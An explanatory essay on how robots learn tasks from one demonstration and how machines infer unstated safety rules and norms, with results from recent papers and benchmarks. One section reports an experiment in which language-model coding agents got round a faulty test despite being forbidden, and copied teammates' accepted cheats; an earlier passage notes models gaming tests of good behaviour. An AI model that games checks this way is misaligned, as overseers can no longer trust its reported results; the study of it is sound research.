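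There is some evidence that equations of this kind describe real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one to predict how much reinforcement learning would amplify different behaviours, based on how common each was at the start and how much reward it earned. The predictions correlated well with the results of 318 training runs (r = 0.79). These results do not test the claim about variety, but they suggest that engineers could measure which traits a planned training run would favour before starting it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Researchers could use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

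The general strategy that spreads could also be a good one. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. This is evidence against the idea that broad training mainly produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that works out what a test rewards would also do well on tests of good behaviour.

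Varied training therefore works well against substitutes such as the end of the level, the usual destination or a reliable partner, as long as the variation separates them from the intended goal. It works poorly against a substitute that depends on being scored, because every training situation has a score. Demonstrations have a similar problem. The joiner knows that the newcomer is watching, so his cut fits both "use a push stick" and "use a push stick when someone is watching". Both rules would still fit if the newcomer saw him cut a hundred other boards on ten other saws, because the newcomer would be watching every time.

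## What can robots now do after watching one demonstration?

Several robot systems released in 2025 and 2026 can carry out unfamiliar tasks after a single demonstration, much as a newcomer can cut a board without being sure which rules the joiner was following. One has potted a plant after a person did it once on video. How well such a robot copes with a changed scene depends on what it takes from the demonstration.

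After watching a joiner saw a board, a robot might copy the path by moving the push stick along the same line, which works only if it can shift the path to wherever the board now lies. It might instead copy the states the objects pass through, with the board first against the fence and then in two pieces beyond the blade, and choose its own movements. Or it might copy the purpose. If the joiner needed a board 8 centimetres wide to fill a gap in a shelf, a robot that understood this could take a board of that width from the rack without using the saw.

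In OpenAI's *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, a simulated arm stacked between two and ten blocks in a layout shown in one demonstration. The researchers trained the network on 140 layouts, with 1,000 demonstrations of each, and tested it on 43 others. The blocks' final positions were enough to identify each task, but on longer tasks a network given the whole demonstration did better than one given only the end, perhaps because the whole demonstration also showed which block to stack first. According to the paper's conclusion, one demonstration may not "fully resolve ambiguity in the objective". The network received the blocks' coordinates, but *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) soon followed with a method that used camera images.

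### Replaying a path

MT3, the system with which Dreczkowski and colleagues taught a robot 1,000 tasks, copies a path relative to the object. The demonstrator starts recording only when the gripper is in position to begin the interaction, such as just in front of a zip. The robot stores the movement with images of the object and a short description, such as "unzip the round pink handbag". When it gets a job, it takes four steps:

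1. It finds the stored demonstrations whose descriptions match the skill, and picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position.
2. It estimates how the object has moved and turned since that demonstration, and adjusts the gripper's starting position to match.
3. It plans its own route to that position.
4. It replays the recorded gripper movements without checking the camera again.

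The robot succeeded in 78% of trials on the 1,000 tasks after one demonstration of each. On 100 further tasks with new objects, it reused a demonstration recorded with a similar object and succeeded in 68% of trials. Wiping, stirring and grasping went especially well, because small errors in position rarely matter and different mugs need much the same grasp.

The failures indicate what a stored path leaves out. The robot could mistake the back of a kettle for the front, because the spout is small compared with the body. Putting a book into a backpack meant lifting the flap with the book, and the robot often failed because flaps that look alike can differ in stiffness. It also can't blend two recordings when a new object needs a motion in between. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test it with obstacles in the way, but they expect it would ignore them and probably collide.

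MT3 never infers a goal. The person who wrote the description and decided when to start recording has already supplied it.

### Following a sequence of views

The robot in *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) receives only a short instruction and an ordinary video of a person, which contains no robot movements to replay. As it works, it repeatedly estimates how far it has got in the demonstrated task, uses the next part of the video to predict what its own cameras should see if the task goes to plan, and works out which movements would produce that view.

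The first stage matters because people and robots work at different speeds. If a person fills a cup in three seconds and the robot takes ten, matching the two by clock time would make the robot put the jug down before the cup is full. HOST instead learns to match them by progress through the task. Measured against human judgments of which moments correspond, its average error was 0.6% of the task, compared with 7.9% for matching by clock time.

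Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps by changing which part of the video the robot used.

| How the robot used the video | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Whole video at once | 21% |
| Section matched by clock time | 29% |
| Section matched by progress | 45% |
| Section matched by progress, which also sets what the robot learns to predict | 62% |

In the last version, the robot learns to predict the view that matches the next stage of the video, rather than its own view a fixed time later. Success fell from 62% to 34% when the robot went straight from the video to movements, without estimating its progress or predicting a view.

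The 62% is an average over tasks that required skills absent from the training data, with 20 trials of each. The best earlier method that used the same videos reached 19%, and the best model given only a written instruction reached 17%. Training a rival model further on 50 robot demonstrations per task brought it to 56%, but this took more than four hours per task, while HOST needed an average of 29 seconds to learn a skill. After the further training, the rival models kept only 20% to 43% of their earlier performance on familiar tasks, whereas HOST's weights never change.

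HOST extracts a sequence of visible states. Its success fell by only 4 percentage points with unfamiliar objects and by 9 when a person moved an object during the task, so it isn't tied to one path. But a robot that follows the stages of a video will probably reproduce visible steps whether or not they matter, so at the saw it might brush away the dust. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that video does not capture contact forces.

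### Following a purpose?

*Introducing S1* (August 2026), from the robotics company Skild AI, presents a robot model that needs no written instruction. In training, S1 receives a demonstration and must predict the right movements for the robot it controls, though the demonstration may show a different scene, camera angle or kind of body. To teach it a new task, a person gives it one video as input. This is in-context learning, because the model's weights stay the same. Skild has not yet explained the model's design in detail, so how S1 turns the video into movements is less clear than in HOST.

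S1 carried out four unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after someone started recording the demonstration. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, quotes Deepak Pathak, the company's chief executive, as saying that after the robot flipped a pancake, staff searched the training data for examples of flipping and found none. He also said that the technology was "not quite" ready for people's homes.

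Skild compared S1 with a version that had the same training data and almost the same design but received written instructions instead of videos. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the average success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 66% with a video and 9% with an instruction. The version with instructions needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of a task to match S1's performance with one. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%.

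However, S1's 66% is a success rate for individual steps, so it can't be compared with HOST's 62%, which counts whole tasks. When the robot failed at a step, a person corrected the failure so that it could attempt the next one. If a task had ten steps, each with an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would complete all ten unaided 1.6% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often S1 finishes a task, because real steps aren't independent.

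Skild's examples suggest that S1 learns more from a video than a path to follow. After a demonstration with a watering can, the robot had only a cup of water, so it watered the plant with that. After a demonstration of filling a glass with juice, the robot's own glass was nearly full, so it only topped it up. In another video, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot performed the step with a controlled movement. Skild concludes that S1 treats the demonstration as a goal rather than a movement to reproduce.

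Copying an end state would explain the first two examples equally well, since wet soil and a full glass are both visible. A model that did what people usually do could also have got all three right without learning much from the video, because people rarely overfill a glass or drop an egg on purpose. A better test would be to have the demonstrator deliberately fill the glass only halfway, since a robot that did the usual thing would fill it to the top. Skild also doesn't report how often S1 behaved like this.

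Another of Skild's experiments suggests that S1 takes a plan from the video as well as a goal. The researchers varied how much the robot's situation differed from the video while keeping it equally familiar from training. S1 still worked when they moved objects by 30 centimetres or swapped them for others with the same use. Its success dropped substantially only when the robot had to do half of the actions with the opposite arm from the one the video implied. A robot that had extracted only the goal should not have been affected, because the goal of watering a plant is the same whichever arm holds the can.

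### Taking an object away

The Imitator Game, a robot benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, changes the robot's scene to test the difference between path, outcome and purpose. In one example, a person makes tea with a tea bag that lies on the right. The table's last column gives average success on real robots across all tested tasks, after some extra training.

| Level | The robot's scene | What it can still copy | Success |
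|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Identical | The movement | 42% |
| L1 | The tea bag is in front | The final state of the objects | 42% |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves instead of a bag | The task of making tea | 39% |
| L3 | Only matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose | 29% |

The benchmark comes with a dataset that pairs human videos with robot recordings. The dataset has 11,700 real pairs and 10,000 simulated ones, covering more than 50 tasks from homes, supermarkets, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. One human video can belong to several pairs, so the same tea-making video may be paired with a recording of a robot steeping a tea bag and another of a robot mixing matcha.

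Zhou and colleagues trained nine models, some in several versions, on up to 45 tasks and tested them on five others. Some models received the video, and others received a detailed written description of it. Without robot demonstrations of the new tasks, the best model succeeded in 13% of simulated trials. On real robots, the best reached 29%.

The figures in the table are higher because the models had trained further on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. They therefore measure how well a model adapts, not what it can learn from one video. About two thirds of the fall in the average from L2 to L3 comes from one model, XSkill, which learns a set of skills common to people and robots. Its score fell from 56% to 29%, while another model scored 33% at both levels.

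Zhou and colleagues conclude that using an object in a different way is the decisive barrier, but this may be too general. To keep the comparison fair and limit the training required, they froze the parts of each model that process images and language and trained only the part that produces movements, which they acknowledge reduces accuracy somewhat. They did not test S1 or HOST. Each task also has only one substitution at each level, so a low score may reflect an awkward choice of substitute.

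In *RoboDemo*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score on the simulated version of the benchmark, 90.7%, but on five tasks that were in the training data. RoboDemo stores what the demonstration shows separately from what the robot has done, so that a mistake doesn't overwrite the plan. In a test on the familiar tasks, separating the two raised the success rate from 73.0% with a single shared memory to 89.5%.

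On the five unfamiliar tasks, RoboDemo succeeded in only 23 of 200 trials (11.5%). It succeeded in 19 of 40 trials at folding a box (47.5%), but in only 4 of 160 trials on the other four tasks. The model from *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored highest in the same comparison, at 22.0%.

| Success on unfamiliar simulated tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDemo | 22% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
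| Zero-WAM | 30% | 14% | 18% | 26% |

In this test, both models did better when an object was missing than when the scene was rearranged, the opposite of the pattern on real robots. Each level had only 50 trials, and The Imitator Game warns that a limited stock of objects and planned movements bias the simulated substitutions. But the result weakens the claim that functional substitution is always the hardest change.

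### Why one example can be enough

Like the block-stacking network, a robot with broad earlier training needs the demonstration mainly to show which task is wanted. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 1,000 tasks it can already do, but far too few to describe how to move two arms.

The robot in *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to learning a task from one demonstration. It assembles toy circuits that have 80 possible layouts. It trained on 20 of them, with 5 to 20 human videos of each, and always received the same instruction, "assemble circuit". Given one video of a layout from the other 60, it built the right circuit in six of ten trials. A model with a simpler kind of memory failed every trial, picking up the wrong parts or assembling them in the wrong order. RoboTTT could already grip the parts and snap them together, so it only had to learn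 from the video which parts to use and in what order. It stores this information by adjusting a small set of "fast weights" as the video plays, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports a similar result on more varied tasks. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59% of trials on ten short tasks, including opening jars and handling zips. The demonstrations were mostly recorded with handheld grippers or on the robot itself. They included the movements as well as the images, so GEN-1.5 received more information than S1 or HOST. In some cases it also learned from a person demonstrating the task with bare hands in view of its cameras.

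Generalist AI, another robotics company, never trained its model GEN-1.5 to learn from examples. The company suggests the ability may come from the repetition in ordinary work. Someone who packs ten boxes in a row is in effect demonstrating how to pack the eleventh, and a model that learns to predict what comes next can learn to continue the pattern. Ten small training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83% and changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. This fits the company's description of this training as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company's most striking examples of improvisation, such as sweeping up a block with a banana instead of a brush, came from models with this kind of extra training, so they don't show what GEN-1.5 can do after one demonstration.

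Varied training also teaches a robot to use the demonstration. On a familiar task, a policy can often predict its next movement from the instruction and what it has just done. It then learns to ignore the video, and fails on new tasks where the video is essential. The robots that ignored changed instructions had a similar problem, because each scene in their training had only one task. When many tasks are possible in the same scene, only the demonstration shows which one is wanted. S1 seems to have needed this variety. With 1,000 hours of training data, it did worse on familiar tasks than the version with written instructions, by 43% to 53%, and it overtook that version only with more data.

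Few datasets pair human videos with robot recordings of thousands of tasks, so Zero-WAM used image and video generators to turn robot recordings into videos of human hands doing the same tasks. This produced 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks. Zero-WAM hid the written instruction in 40% of these examples. It also trained the network to predict several later stages of the task, which is hard to do from the last few movements alone.

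A test of the videos' effect alone compared two models trained on the same 43 simulated tasks, one with videos and the other with written instructions. On seven new tasks, the model trained with videos succeeded in 36% of trials and the other in 11%. Adding the wider training raised the video model's success rate to 47%, although it still stacked three blocks in only 9% of trials. The videos in these tests were computer-generated too. On a real robot that had to move three objects in an order given by a video, Zero-WAM succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 10% for a competing model given a detailed written description.

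A robot also learns from the pairs what it can ignore. Many of Zero-WAM's pairs differ in background, viewpoint and object position, so the model learns that these can change without changing the task. If engineers paired two recordings of a saw cut because both produced an 8-centimetre board, but only one operator used a push stick, the model could learn to ignore the stick too.

### What counts as success

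The scores for these systems measure different things, and none of them records whether the robot kept to the demonstrator's precautions or norms.

| System | What it receives | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | Robot recording and description | A single interaction, such as opening a bottle |
| HOST | Human video and instruction | A whole task |
| S1 | Human video | One step, with human help after failures |
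| GEN-1.5 | Mostly recordings that include movements | A short task |
| RoboTTT | Human video and a fixed instruction | A whole circuit |

For HOST, human evaluators checked each trial against criteria for completing the task. In the simulated Imitator Game, a trial succeeds if the objects are in the right state at the end. A robot that cut the joiner's board to the right width with the guard up and no push stick would score as well by either standard as one that worked safely. The human judges in the Imitator Game also rated each robot's imitation from 0 to 10. They might have marked down a missing precaution, but they could also have marked down clumsiness, and the average rating doesn't separate the two.

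An evaluator also can't tell from a success rate whether a robot's departure from the demonstration was sensible or dangerous. S1 left out the demonstrator's mistake with the egg and did the task better as a result. A robot that left out the push stick at the saw would also be omitting part of the demonstration, and nearly all of its cuts would still succeed. To catch the difference, the evaluator would have to list the demonstration's precautions beforehand and check the recording of every trial for them, including the successful ones.

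## Can a machine work out unstated rules from what it sees?

Many workshop rules exist only in what people do, so it is hard to list the precautions in a demonstration. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer rules from behaviour, such as finding moments when a demonstrator puts in more effort than the goal seems to require.

### A detour as evidence

Suppose a joiner carries a board from the rack to the door while a colleague uses the table saw. The shorter route crosses the line of the blade, where a board would fly if the saw kicked it back. A newcomer sees the joiner take the longer route around the bench.

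Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to calculate whether a detour like this points to a ban. The learner starts with a model of the task that includes the reward but not the rules. As with Boltzmann rationality, better choices are more likely but not certain. The probability of a route ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

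where R(ξ) is the route's total reward, β is again the demonstrator's reliability, and Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted routes. A ban removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable.

Suppose the short way is worth −4 and the long way −6, with β = 1. If both are permitted, their weights are e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, so the joiner takes the long way about 12% of the time. If a rule forbids the short way, he always takes the long way. He is therefore about 8.4 times (1/0.119) as likely to take the long way with the rule as without it.

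How convinced the newcomer should be depends on what he believed before. If he gave the ban a 5% chance, the odds were 1 to 19. After the first detour they are 8.4 to 19, or a probability of about 31%. A second detour would raise this to 79% and a third to 97%, but only if the joiner chooses his route independently each time. If the joiner goes around the bench out of habit, or to pass the kettle, more detours add little evidence of a ban.

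With two routes, the odds that a rule forbids the one not taken grow by a factor of 1 + exp(β × the advantage of the route not taken). The evidence for a rule is therefore stronger when the other route had more to offer.

| Route not taken | Its value | Value of route taken | Factor in favour of a ban | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far easier | −4 | −10 | 404 | 96% |
| Easier | −4 | −6 | 8.4 | 31% |
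| Slightly easier | −4 | −4.5 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Much harder | −10 | −6 | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| Blocked by shelves | – | −6 | 1 | 5% |

Picking up a push stick belongs in the third row because it takes only a moment, and a precaution that takes little effort is weak evidence of a rule. The joiner's bare hands belong in the fourth row. He had no reason to want gloves for a smooth board, so the newcomer can infer little about gloves from his not wearing them. In the last row, the joiner would have gone around the bench with or without a ban, so the newcomer learns nothing about whether there is one.

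Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraints under consideration as equally likely, rather than starting from a low probability like 5%, and choose the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, which here would be the ban. Taken literally, this would always favour a rule forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. To avoid that, the method considers only simple bans, each on one location, action or feature of the task. It repeatedly adds the ban that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration, and stops when another ban would barely improve the fit.

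Scobee and Sastry gave the method 100 demonstrations in a simulated grid. It recovered many of the true bans but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, it matched the observed behaviour closely by adding bans that did not exist.

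They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method had already learned a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. From the new paths, it correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three empty ones.

The method represents obstacles and norms in the same way, as constraints. Scobee and Sastry's examples of constraints include both a speed limit and the power of a car's engine. But the difference between an obstacle and a norm matters when circumstances change. If someone clears away an obstacle, people can walk straight across, but removing the shelves beside the saw does not make it acceptable to cross the line of the blade.

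The method also requires that every demonstration obey the rule. If 50 joiners go around the bench and one cuts across, the method cannot infer a rule against cutting across. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest allowing for rules that people occasionally break.

### Newer ways to infer constraints

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took this method as its starting point and gave its name to a line of research. A common approach now is to train a policy and a constraint against each other, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. The policy tries to earn the known reward within the current constraint. The learner then looks for the constraint c that best separates its own policy π from the expert's policy π_E:

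ĉ = argmax [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)]

Here J(π, c) measures how much a policy enters situations that c penalizes. If the robot keeps crossing the line of the blade and the joiner never does, the new constraint will penalize crossing it. The robot then looks for another route, and the process repeats. The constraint can also penalize harmless behaviour, such as entering a corner of the shop that the joiner happens never to use. Using several tasks with different rewards helps, because a single constraint must then fit the expert's behaviour in all of them.

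This approach assumes that the learner already knows what the joiner wants. If he avoids the saw only because he dislikes noise, a learner that doesn't know this may infer a rule against walking near it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for this assumption and for treating all demonstrators as the same type of person. Its method groups demonstrations by what people seem to want, then learns preferences for each group and constraints common to all. If a joiner in a hurry and one with plenty of time both go around the bench, a shared rule explains the detour better than either one's preferences.

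Other methods learn without anyone breaking the rule. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations. Its method chooses where the next demonstration should start and end to test the most uncertain parts of the constraint. The experiments used simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and a real seven-joint robot arm. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, trained policies to respect the constraints shown in experts' behaviour, including several types at once.

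These advances help most when a learner can watch several people or ask for another demonstration. A newcomer who has seen one joiner make one trip has no groups to compare and is still at about 31%.

### What a room's condition reveals

A room also contains evidence of what its occupants did before the learner arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that Alice tells to go to a purple door. She forgets to mention the vase along the route. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

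Their method considers many possible rewards θ. For each, it calculates how likely the room would be to reach its present state s₀, adding up every history τ that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

An intact vase is more likely if Alice dislikes breaking vases, so it is evidence that she does. The state of the carpet would be the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so the robot learns little from it. The robot combines the inferred reward with its instruction and walks around the vase.

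A simpler robot, penalized for any change, also saved the vase. But in a room with a moving toy train, it immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences learned to keep the train intact and ignore its position. In another test, it saw apples in a basket, inferred that she wanted them picked, and picked more without being told to. Shah and colleagues point out that people may not want a robot to take on tasks this way.

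The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had no chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. This is the same problem as the blocked shortcut. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered that she might have passed the vase, and so avoided it.

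The experiments used small grids, with the effects of every action known and the relevant features chosen by hand. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and Abbeel (2021) replaced much of this with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from one state.

A joiner's uninjured hands are evidence of the same kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has made 100,000 cuts without injury, and that one unprotected cut in 10,000 causes an injury. If he had never taken precautions, his chance of making that many cuts unhurt would be about 1 in 22,000. His hands reflect the results of every cut he has made, so they are stronger evidence than a single safe cut. But the newcomer can't tell from them whether the guard, the riving knife or the push stick protected him. Joiners who were badly hurt may also have left the trade, so the newcomer may not see them.

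### Learning norms from a group

A learner that watches several people can look for rules they all seem to follow even against their own interests. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested this in a simulated orchard. Agents earned rewards by eating apples, which grew back more slowly if the agents picked too many or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they did not pick apples in other agents' territory, and those with the role of cleaner cleaned the river once it was more than 30% polluted.

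A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps, starting with a list of 68 possible norms. After each step, it used Bayes' rule to compare how likely the others' actions would be with and without each norm. For example, an agent that walks past apples in someone else's territory gives up a reward for no obvious reason unless a norm forbids taking them. The learner assumed that everyone knew the same norms and generally complied.

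The learner accepted a norm once its probability reached 95%. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which works out to about four real norms and nine false ones. It accepted more of both as it watched longer. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it had accepted were real.

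Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons for the imaginary norms. Some concerned situations that never happened. Because the agents cleaned the river regularly, it never became very dirty, and the learner inferred that moving while it was very dirty was forbidden. Other imaginary norms overlapped with real ones, since an agent that cleans at 30% pollution also seems to obey a rule to clean at 40%. The learner judged each norm separately, so accepting one did not count as evidence against the other.

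The learner also had trouble with a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples but had to chase after them to do so. After 300 steps, it gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because it could not distinguish an obligation that people struggled to meet from one that did not exist.

The researchers then replaced agents with new ones over several generations. A prohibition on overpicking persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, partly because only agents with the right role demonstrated them. In groups that began with no norms, the agents came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. Three-year-olds similarly infer rules that don't exist when they object to a new way of moving a block.

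### What a model already knows

Safety manuals explain why a joiner uses a push stick, so a model trained on large amounts of text may already have learned the reason. This knowledge could replace some of the correction that apprentices get from workmates. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests for measuring it. The paper also tested giving models written rules, called constitutions, and amending the rules automatically.

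Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) followed with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They based 319 written scenes and 287 videos on injury reports from US hospitals, and added 164 images that test whether a model respects the stated limits of a robot's body. In one written scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model must identify the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action would help.

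| Test, September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action affects the danger | 74% correct for the top models |
| Choose objects that a robot may handle, given its stated limits | Limits violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models identified dangers more reliably than they worked out how to respond to them. They also did worse with videos than with text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples of physical limits, and it violated fewer limits than any of the large general models.

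In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's work and hands the movements to another model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new test at the same time, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, intervenes in emergencies, holds back tasks that the robot probably can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear.

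Refusing a harmful request is different from doing a harmless job safely. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six current models four unsafe instructions for a robot. Four of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. But a model shouldn't refuse to cut a board to 8 centimetres, because the danger there comes from how the robot makes the cut.

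IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, comes closer to testing this. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), some of the benchmark's safety conditions apply before each action and others only to the final state. In one scenario, the robot must wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, so it should take the blender out first. A test that checked only whether the sink was clean would not catch a robot that wiped it before removing the blender.

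A model may also be able to identify a precaution but fail to take it unless prompted. *SafeRelBench* (2026) includes a prompt to consider protective equipment and safe methods before every action. Good plans made with this prompt would show that the model can find precautions when asked, but a robot that has just watched a video of a saw cut may get no such reminder. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that multiple-choice questions can't reproduce a situation in which each action changes the risk.

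General knowledge also doesn't cover the rules of a particular shop. A model may have learned that push sticks protect fingers, but not whether this shop's rule for using them depends on the board's width or its length, and what it sees there can mislead it.

### When others break the rule

An agent may know a rule and still break it after seeing others do so. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using language-model agents that wrote programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade the agents to get around the tests, so an honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent made its program pass anyway.

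The agents often worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic check labelled each program as accepted or rejected. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, of which 16,129 ran on gpt-5.6-luna. In the first experiment, 7% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

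One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each group:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% shows that agents did not always need an example to cheat. Many gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated after being told only that the system accepted any program that passed the tests. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

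Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that checked the programs approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents can learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that when a cheat is rejected, they can still see how it was done.

Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

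Building crews pass on unsafe habits in a similar way, as happened with the apprentice carpenters who climbed without a third ladder. But apprentices can lose their jobs for objecting, and the agents faced no such threat. The carpenters also could have finished the work safely, while the agents could never pass the test with an honest program.

The agents' habit was also easier to break than an apprentice's, which stays with him when he changes employer. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet when the networks moved on to a second problem, all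 3,055 agents followed the rule.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results may not apply to robots. But they show a risk in learning rules from behaviour, because a learner that treats compliance as evidence for a rule will usually treat an unpunished violation as evidence against it.

### Keeping the purpose or keeping the steps

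A robot that learns from a demonstration must decide which steps to keep, and doing the job well seems to be in tension with doing it safely. This claim is based on argument rather than experiment.

A learner that keeps the purpose of a demonstration but drops steps that seem useless will often improve on it, as Skild AI's robot did when it left out the demonstrator's mistake with an egg. But a precaution also seems useless when nothing goes wrong. If one in 10,000 cuts made without a push stick causes an injury, a robot testing whether the stick mattered would need to make about 30,000 cuts without it to have a 95% chance of seeing an injury, and it would have concluded long before then that the stick only slowed it down.

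A learner that copies every step will use the push stick but won't know when it is needed. If the joiner wears gloves to carry rough planks and the demonstration ends before he reaches the saw, a robot or person copying him may keep the gloves on at the blade, where they are a hazard. Copying is even less useful for a robot because its body is different. The robot gains nothing from safety glasses, but it needs to keep bystanders away from flying wood, which the joiner may not have had to do if he was alone.

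One compromise is to keep an unexplained step unless it would lose more than it saves on average. Suppose a learner loses 1 point for performing the step and 100,000 for an injury, and a real precaution prevents one injury in 10,000 cuts. A real precaution then saves 10 points per cut on average, so the step is worth keeping if there is more than a 10% chance that it is one. A newcomer who is 12% sure about the push stick should therefore keep using it. The same reasoning supports brushing away the dust and gives him little reason not to hum.

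This compromise doesn't help when the push stick is missing or the gloves are in the wrong place, because the learner then has to know what the step is for. The tension is therefore strongest for learners that recognize only visible results as purposes. A robot that recognized "keep fingers away from the blade" as one of the joiner's purposes could drop the humming, keep the push stick, and make another if it was lost. A large model may already have enough information about saws to do this. It is much less likely to have the information that the joiner takes the long way around the bench because a floorboard on the short way is loose.

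## What helps when added to a demonstration?

The joiner could briefly tell the newcomer about the loose floorboard, so the newcomer wouldn't have to infer anything from the detour. He can also choose a more informative board to cut, exaggerate a movement, point out what matters, or watch the newcomer's first attempt. Each of these clears up something different and has its own drawback.

### Choosing a better board

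A demonstrator can remove some ambiguity without saying anything. Both workplace rules on push sticks require the stick for a short, narrow board. For a board 20 centimetres wide and 25 long, the operator pushes by hand under the rule based on width but uses the stick under the rule based on length. A joiner who cuts this board shows which rule his shop follows, and the cut takes no longer than any other.

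Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, worked out how a helpful teacher should choose examples and what a learner can infer from the choice. They call this pedagogical sampling. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis h, and chooses a demonstration d with probability

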